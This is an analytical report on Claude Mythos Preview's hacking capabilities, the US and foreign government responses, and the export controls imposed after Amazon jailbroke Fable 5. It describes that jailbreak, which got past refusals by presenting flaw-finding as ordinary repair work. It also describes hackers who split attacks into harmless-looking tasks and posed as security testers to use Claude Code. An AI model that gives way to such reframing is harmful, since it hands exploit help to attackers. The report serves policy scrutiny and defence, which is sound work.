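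Anthropic staff described the method the same day in a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and used a prompt of roughly a paragraph to ask the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program and tested its guesses. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and another copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and interesting. Human contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

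Outsiders could examine a few results immediately because maintainers had already patched the flaws in the three examples that Anthropic showcased. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, which Carlini and colleagues themselves thought would be hard to exploit. Only the third, a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel, let an attacker take complete control of a machine, starting from an ordinary user's access.

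Readers had to take the rest largely on trust. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from files, which would let anyone confirm later that Anthropic had possessed a particular document on 7 April. But a hash does not reveal a file's contents, and they pointed out that the files could even be empty. To support the severity ratings, they reported that contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them.

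The clearest sign of a jump came from a test of exploit development. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it 181 times. According to a footnote, the target was an imitation of one part of Firefox, without the browser's sandbox (a barrier that stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer) or its other extra defences. The comparison between the two models is still informative, but most of those 181 exploits could not have taken over a real Firefox user's computer on their own. Carlini and colleagues also described a browser exploit that did escape its sandboxes, but they released only hashes of their browser attack chains.

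### The meeting at the Treasury

Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the bank chiefs at the Treasury on 7 April. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) named the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, could not attend. His bank was the only one among Anthropic's launch partners, so it was the most likely to have first-hand experience of the model.

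The officials were almost certainly relying on what Anthropic had told them privately, not on its blog post. Bessent had been asking AI companies about the subject a week earlier, and officials had arranged the meeting at short notice while many of the bankers were in Washington for a trade group's event. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) may have started its own testing by then, but the first reports of that testing came two weeks later.

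The officials made fairly modest requests. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that it was meant to make sure the banks knew about possible future risks and were taking precautions. Heise online, citing Bloomberg, reported that the government had also asked banks to search for vulnerabilities with Mythos. If Anthropic had exaggerated, the banks would have lost some staff time and fixed some flaws early, whereas ignoring a true warning could have been very expensive. It was therefore reasonable for the officials to act on thin evidence, but that does not explain why they left so little for anyone to check. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* notes that the meeting produced no rules, record or public statement, and proposes that agencies keep a written summary of such meetings.

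The public learned of the meeting from the press on about 10 April. That day Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". But Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available and had decided on a limited launch after feedback from early users. Both accounts could be partly true, but Hassett's made the company's own release decision sound like a government safeguard.

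### Canada, the UK and the euro area

Other countries followed within days. The Bank of Canada met with the country's major banks and financial firms on 10 April to discuss Mythos. Bloomberg, citing the Telegraph, reported that the Bank of England would meet bank and insurance executives. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security was examining the model, according to heise online, and its president, Claudia Plattner, expected "upheavals" in how people deal with security flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission said on 17 April it was in talks with Anthropic about the company's models, including some not yet released in Europe.

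Most of these officials seem to have had little beyond Anthropic's posts and news coverage. No published account shows that the Bank of Canada had used the model or seen an independent test before its meeting. Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) reported that finance officials from around the world had "far more questions than answers" about Mythos when they gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The officials held meetings and made statements, none of which restricted anyone, so their responses stayed near the bottom of the scale of legal force.

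The UK was better placed because it had a government laboratory, the AI Security Institute, that could run its own tests. By 17 April, the institute had published the first detailed outside evidence about the model, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

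Capture-the-flag tasks test skills one at a time, so the institute also ran a simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next-best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems, though it got stuck on the ordinary computer network and never properly reached the industrial part.

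The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have. The test also did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. Large banks are presumably among the best-defended companies in the world, so the test did not settle whether the model could attack them, which was the most relevant question for the people at the Treasury meeting.

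### Who had the model in Washington

Within the US government, the agencies responsible for dealing with the problem did not always have access to the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 19 April reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, although the department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over the military's use of its models. Two days later, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI was said to be testing the model, but that CISA, which advises banks and power companies, had only been briefed. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, though Axios could not establish whether this had slowed the agency's efforts to get access.

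CISA received full access around the end of May or early June. Defense One (2026) reported in June that the agency had had access for about a week and still lacked clear guidance from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director on how to use the model. The dispute with the Pentagon added to the difficulty. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) described the subject as a "hot potato" for Trump's officials.

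Congress was also behind in learning about the model. Anthropic and OpenAI briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in late April, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) called it one of the first such briefings for lawmakers. State officials had even less direct information. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's 28 April bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), gave the launch date as 14 April, a week after the actual date.

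By May, parts of the US government had their own evidence, and an official with the right clearance could have asked the NSA how well the model worked. Neither the NSA nor CAISI had published its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether they strengthened or weakened the case for an order.

### The order Trump postponed, and the one he signed

The White House considered several kinds of oversight that spring. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use. Two days later, Hassett said officials were studying a process in which new models would reach the public only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Such a rule would have gone much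 further than anything Trump signed.

Trump was due to sign a voluntary version on 21 May, with technology executives watching, but called the event off hours beforehand, saying the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), he had just spoken with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and his adviser David Sacks, and one source said that Trump "just hates regulation". Semafor reported that OpenAI had supported the order. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which published the draft, also cited a Politico report that some chief executives could not attend. The objections that Axios and Gizmodo describe were about speed, China, the choice of agency and the fear that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory, not about whether Mythos could do what Anthropic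 said.

White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the plan, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump approved a revised text on the evening of 1 June and signed it the next day without a ceremony (Fortune, 2026).

The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has two main parts. The first, on defence, requires agencies to strengthen government systems and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The second, on new models, requires agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give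 the government early access to those models.

Comparing the draft with the signed text turns up very few changes:

| | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government's early access to a covered model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's part in consultations | Through the director of its standards institute, NIST | Through the Commerce Secretary, acting through that director |
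| Mandatory licensing of new models | Not authorized | Not authorized, in the same words |

The remaining differences are small edits, such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government". Some industry officials had wanted a 14-day window, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR, which called the result a minor win for the industry in what was practically the same document. CyberScoop reported that Sacks called the shorter window "a game changer". Under the text, the window comes before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which could be well before the public gets it. WIRED instead presented it as 30 days before public release.

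Neither version mentions Mythos, Anthropic or any test result. As with California's SB 53, the duties would still make sense if a particular claim turned out to be wrong. The classified benchmark is meant to let the government produce its own evidence.

### How far did Mythos cause the order?

On the first day of his second term, Trump had revoked President Joe Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributed the administration's change since then to Mythos. *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, from the law firm A&O Shearman, credited both Mythos's April launch and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber with reshaping the administration's policy. The timing supports these accounts, as does Hassett's public explanation, which he gave when asked about models like Mythos.

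The only direct evidence against this account comes from a single anonymous source, one of two for Axios' 4 May story, who said that the testing framework had been in the works before Mythos. That framework was for models that governments themselves use, and the Pentagon was in charge of it. The June order covers models before their release and gives the Treasury a leading part. The earlier work may have supplied some ideas or a starting draft, but it was a different policy.

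Rival models are a better reason for doubt. OpenAI was finalizing a similar model the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the officials who spoke to WIRED named both GPT-5.5 and Mythos as concerns. If Anthropic had said nothing, the White House would probably have faced much the same question within weeks, though it might have felt less urgent without a company refusing to release its own product.

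The Treasury's role is the most specific sign that Mythos influenced the executive order. CISA and NIST usually take the lead on software vulnerabilities, and a technology industry source told Axios it was "not clear" what expertise the Treasury had. Fortune (2026) later explained that Bessent had led the response to Mythos largely because of the threat to the global financial system. Bessent had also complained that a White House cyber official was moving too slowly, which led to what *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) called a "turf clash". The think tank CSIS saw the Treasury's clearinghouse as a sign of both the importance of banks and Bessent's personal involvement (*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*). An order that grew only out of the Pentagon plan seems unlikely to have put the Treasury in charge of coordinating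 software patches.

Mythos therefore probably explains the order's timing and the Treasury's large role in it. It does not explain the cut from 90 days to 30, which came from industry pressure rather than new test results, or the choice of a voluntary scheme. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) traces the voluntary approach to the commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. The administration that issued the order went beyond voluntary measures later in June, when it imposed export controls on Mythos's successors.

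### Which parts of the claim held up?

Sceptics had a reasonable case in April. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic, guessed in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the model was "probably not as bad as they say". He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that the test conditions and the role of humans were unclear. Carlini and colleagues had described much of their method, but nobody outside a small group could repeat it. Marcus still thought the episode strengthened the case for government oversight, because the public could not tell a justified warning from advertising. Other critics accepted that the model was powerful but objected to the restrictions. Some open-source developers told Fortune that every defender should have it, not only Anthropic's chosen partners.

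The best overall check, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, was published on 11 June, nine days after Trump signed the order. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of them measuring exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sets of tests. Anthropic built one of them and supported the development of two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so the fourth, UK AISI's simulated attacks, deserves extra weight.

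Epoch AI also cleared up an argument over whether Mythos Preview was any better than GPT-5.5, which arose because people were using the name for different versions of the model. Some of the first benchmark results came from an early version, saved during development, that was very close to GPT-5.5, so people who saw no lead were often right about that version. The version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger. Several popular benchmarks added to the confusion because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

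The same confusion may affect UK AISI's first report. The institute's first test recorded no success on Cooling Tower, but it later found that the April version could complete it in 3 of 10 attempts. The first test probably used the earlier version. If so, the figures governments read in April understated the capability of the model Anthropic's partners already had.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 organizations, the number of newly recorded high and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and OpenAI was running a similar programme. With that much new spending, older models might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI cites the security startup AISLE, which says that even small open models can recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic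 showcased. Recognizing a flaw is generally easier than finding it in a large program, so this objection is weaker than it may sound.

Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was a harder test because its code is among the most heavily audited in the world and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four more that were not real. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found issues better than earlier tools had. Curl is an extreme case, since there may have been little left to find. By contrast, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Neither result shows what the two models would find in the same code on the same budget, and in June no public benchmark that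 still left room for higher scores measured that.

Anthropic's claim of "thousands" of serious flaws can be checked more directly. In an update of 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave these figures for its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own count | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked so far, out of those 6,202 | 1,752 |
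| Real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |

Independent security firms did nearly all of the checking. If the unchecked flaws prove serious at the same rate as the checked ones, the scan will have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, so "thousands" looks right, though it is a projection. In April, contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings for 89% of a small sample. But by late May, more than a third of the checked flaws that the model had rated high or critical had turned out to be less serious or not real. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

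The claim about exploits therefore held up well, but the claim about discovery held up only in part. Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but it is unclear how much better it was than models that anyone could already buy. Anthropic also came to emphasize exploits more. On 22 May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. The difference affects governments' priorities. A model that builds exploits quickly shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack on it, so the most useful response is to install patches faster. Organizations could start doing that without access to Mythos, and could also search their own code with older models, as Carlini and colleagues had advised on the first day.

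Anthropic's forecast of how long defenders had was less accurate. Graham had expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities in 6 to 18 months. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 came close to the early version of Mythos Preview, though it was still behind the April version.

The threat to banks had prompted the first government action, but it remained the least tested of the risks. None of the examples Anthropic published in April involved a bank's own systems, and UK AISI had tested the model only on networks without defenders. The May update included one banking case, in which Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

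## How did one unpublished test report lead to export controls on two models?

Ten days after Trump signed his voluntary order on AI and hacking, his administration used export controls to force two AI models off the market. A test report by Amazon researchers, which neither Amazon nor the government has published, prompted the decision. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Nobody seems to dispute that the model did what they described, but people disagree about whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they could not already get from other models. Officials have published no test that resolves this.

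### From launch to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, which had begun with Mythos Preview in April. Fable 5, the same underlying model, went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set these to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material. The company also warned at launch that it probably could not make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

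Anthropic was therefore claiming both that the underlying model could hack better than any other and that Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using that ability. Amazon's report was relevant mainly to the claim about safeguards.

Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak within days of the launch and promptly told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the news reached the government almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his team's finding during a call with White House officials about something else on 11 June. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the most advanced models, including those from other companies.

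That version comes from two people familiar with Amazon. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. Axios did not name them or say whether they had done their own tests, so they may have had independent evidence or may just have been passing on the same news.

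The two sides also disagree about Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that early that day the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

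Lutnick's letter restricted access only for foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

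### What the report showed

Only one outside expert appears to have read Amazon's report before the shutdown. Anthropic had sent it to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, who described it in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, an older line of Anthropic models. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could also learn something from the answer.

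Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described a technique that had turned up "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June the company added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Writing such code is a step closer to an attack than finding a flaw, and the first statement would have been more informative if it had included this detail.

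David Sacks gave the most detailed public version of the administration's case in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner had got through the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks was no longer the White House's AI czar, and he presented the post as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico account that officials felt they had enough "proof".

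Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed nothing special. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the same flaws when given the same tasks. It said every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model tested.

Moussouris went further and denied that the technique was a bypass, arguing that defenders need this kind of help with repairs. Anthropic's own description seems more accurate, because Fable 5 refused the job in one wording and did it in another. The second wording therefore got past the safeguards, even if they blocked the job only as a precaution. Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defence. Anthropic did train a new classifier that blocks the technique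 in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more routine coding and debugging, so she was right about the drawback.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports their argument that Anthropic's models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories could speak from daily experience about what other models do, but according to Moussouris they had not read Amazon's report, so their signatures don't confirm her reading of it.

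The administration reportedly objected to Moussouris on political grounds. Kahn cites an Axios source who said officials saw her as a "radical Democrat", although she sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. A better reason for caution is that Anthropic chose her. The government could have addressed that by choosing a second expert to review the report and publishing both experts' conclusions.

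### The missing comparison

The risk a model adds is the difference between what attackers can do with it and what they can do without it, so a test of one model cannot measure that risk. Suppose a jailbroken Fable 5 finds nine of the ten flaws in a program (the numbers are invented). If a model that anyone can already use also finds nine, withdrawing Fable 5 takes nothing away from attackers, but if the other model finds only two, withdrawing Fable 5 may protect a lot of people.

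Amazon's researchers did test more than one model, but all of them were Anthropic's, and Moussouris does not report how the results compared. At least three other organizations then tested some part of the matter:

| Tester | What it examined | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on code with known or planted flaws | Descriptions by Moussouris and Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Other models, including OpenAI's and Moonshot's, on the tasks in Amazon's report | A short summary of the results |
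| NSA | Whether Amazon's finding held up | A press account of its conclusion |
| CAISI | Fable 5's old and new safeguards | One sentence by Anthropic |

Only Anthropic is known to have made the key comparison. It had an obvious interest in the result, but anyone with the report and ordinary access to the other models could repeat the test in about an afternoon. If Anthropic was wrong, Amazon or the government could easily have shown it.

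The result is also less conclusive than Anthropic made it sound. If even Haiku 4.5 can write the exploit, the task is too easy to show any difference between models, like the benchmarks on which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum. Officials feared that the same technique might release much more dangerous abilities. To find out, testers would have to try it on hard tasks, where Mythos 5 clearly beats GPT-5.5, and see whether the jailbroken Fable 5 performed more like Mythos 5 or GPT-5.5. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not described a test of this kind.

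An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That may be true of the underlying models, but the administration and Anthropic were arguing about how much of Mythos's ability was accessible through the hole in Fable 5's safeguards, which the official's comparison doesn't show.

Four members of the House, two from each party, noticed the gap within a week. In a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one model and whether it was present in models still in public use. They also asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and requested the results.

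A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House had the NSA check Amazon's findings, and the agency concluded that users could remove the guardrails. That would confirm that the jailbreak worked, but the finding covers only one model. Any tests that informed the demand on Friday afternoon must also have been quick, since Amazon had contacted officials only the day before.

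In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong". Perhaps CAISI reached that view only after 12 June, or thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for this model. A report from CAISI would settle the question, but it has not published one.

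### An order that needs no published finding

Lutnick could act within a day because he used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for particular exports. He relied on section 744.22 of the export regulations administered by BIS, which lets the bureau inform a company "individually by specific notice". BIS must cite an "unacceptable risk" that the product will end up in military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. The section does not require BIS to publish its evidence, show it to the company or wait for a reply. A company can apply for a licence, but BIS starts from a presumption of refusal.

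Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a letter to a single company also avoids the period of public notice and comment that industry-wide rules normally go through. Kessler told the House committee that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

This secrecy suits the way officials have usually used the letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about sales to specific customers in China. The evidence in such cases may be intelligence about the buyer, and publishing it could expose a source. The letter to Anthropic, however, covered every foreign national, and the evidence was a software test that officials could have described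 in general terms, as Moussouris did.

Lutnick's stated reason also differed from the jailbreak. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that he cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. He did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

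The jailbreak does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, either. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to get around, and only chosen partners could use it. Concern about who those partners were better explains its inclusion. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, which also means it was not a neutral judge of Amazon's findings.

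Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If the suspicion was correct, GPT-5.5's ability to match a jailbroken Fable 5 on a few easy tasks would matter much less, because the group would have had all of Mythos's abilities. But the claim rests on one unnamed source, and Albergotti could not identify the group or establish how the White House learned of the suspected access. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

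Lawyers doubt that the order was legal. People who use Fable 5 over the internet exchange text with it but never receive the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, in which BIS treated remote access to software as outside export controls. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought the government lacked this power. Rozenshtein nevertheless considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but called the facts murky. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive.

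### How the controls ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June, but the first round of talks ended two days later with the controls still in place. Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, in which he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list and to its own foreign employees. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5, the model with more safeguards, stayed under the controls for another four days.

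Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives the terms from a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can bring the controls back if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments.

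Anthropic separately promised to give officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for testing them. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are. One criterion would be how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools already allow.

Officials published no more evidence for lifting the controls than they had for imposing them. Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) found it unclear which changes had persuaded officials. The new classifier is the obvious candidate, although blocking one technique does little to stop a foreign intelligence service from gaining access through a partner, which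 was closer to the risk in the original letter.

The episode also changed what "voluntary" meant in the June executive order. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools" it could use if they did not follow the path in the order. Before the end of June, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

### A partner's warning and a developer's

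In April, officials had acted on a developer's warning about its own model. In June, they acted on a warning from one of that developer's partners, even though the developer disputed it. A partner's claim has some advantages as evidence. Anthropic had much more reason than Amazon to describe Fable 5's safeguards as strong. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models through its cloud service, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown and is unlikely to have made the problem up.

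A direct rival would have had the opposite incentive, so it matters who the other five callers were. Even someone with no reason to lie can run an incomplete test. Amazon's apparent honesty makes it more likely that the jailbreak worked, but it is not evidence of what GPT-5.5 would have done with the same code.

The developer's claim was also easier to challenge, because anyone could read Anthropic's launch post, whereas Amazon's report went only to a few people. Anthropic had a copy, but it said the government gave it only verbal evidence, and it had to work out which document the directive was based on. Officials therefore had little chance to hear an informed objection before they acted, even from the company that knew the model best.

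The government's case needed both companies' claims. The jailbreak was alarming only because of the capabilities the safeguards were meant to block, and officials knew about those mainly from Anthropic, which had been telling them since the spring that its Mythos models were exceptionally dangerous. Sacks used this against the company, writing that it had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Officials who fully accepted Anthropic's claim needed only modest evidence of a hole in the safeguards to conclude that the public now had the weapon. Jassy had warned about every company's advanced models, but the order that followed applied only to Anthropic's.

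## How does a claim change between the lab's report and a policy document?

Claims often change on the way to a decision, but usually in private, so nobody can trace the changes. One case from before the Mythos models is fully documented in public. In November 2025, Anthropic published a threat report about hackers who had used its model Claude. Within five weeks, the story had appeared in the press, two letters from members of Congress and a House hearing. The figure "80-90%" appears at almost every stage.

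### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* on 13 November 2025 as a full report and a shorter blog post for general readers. Hackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

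The hackers first built software that split each attack into small tasks and handed them to copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the hackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. A person had to approve the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take.

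The full report puts the AI's share at 80 to 90% of "tactical operations". Anthropic based this on the speed of the activity, the number of requests and the pattern of use, but did not say whether it had counted tasks, requests or hours. Two worked examples in the report allow a rough check by time. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spends two to ten minutes on review and approval. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spends five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, Claude did at least 85% of the work in both examples, so the estimate is believable for the attacks themselves.

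The figure for tactical work leaves out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the whole system and "human intensive", according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. A share of the tactical work is therefore a narrower claim than a share of the whole effort. Anthropic blurred the two in its own report by estimating the human part at 10 to 20% of "total effort".

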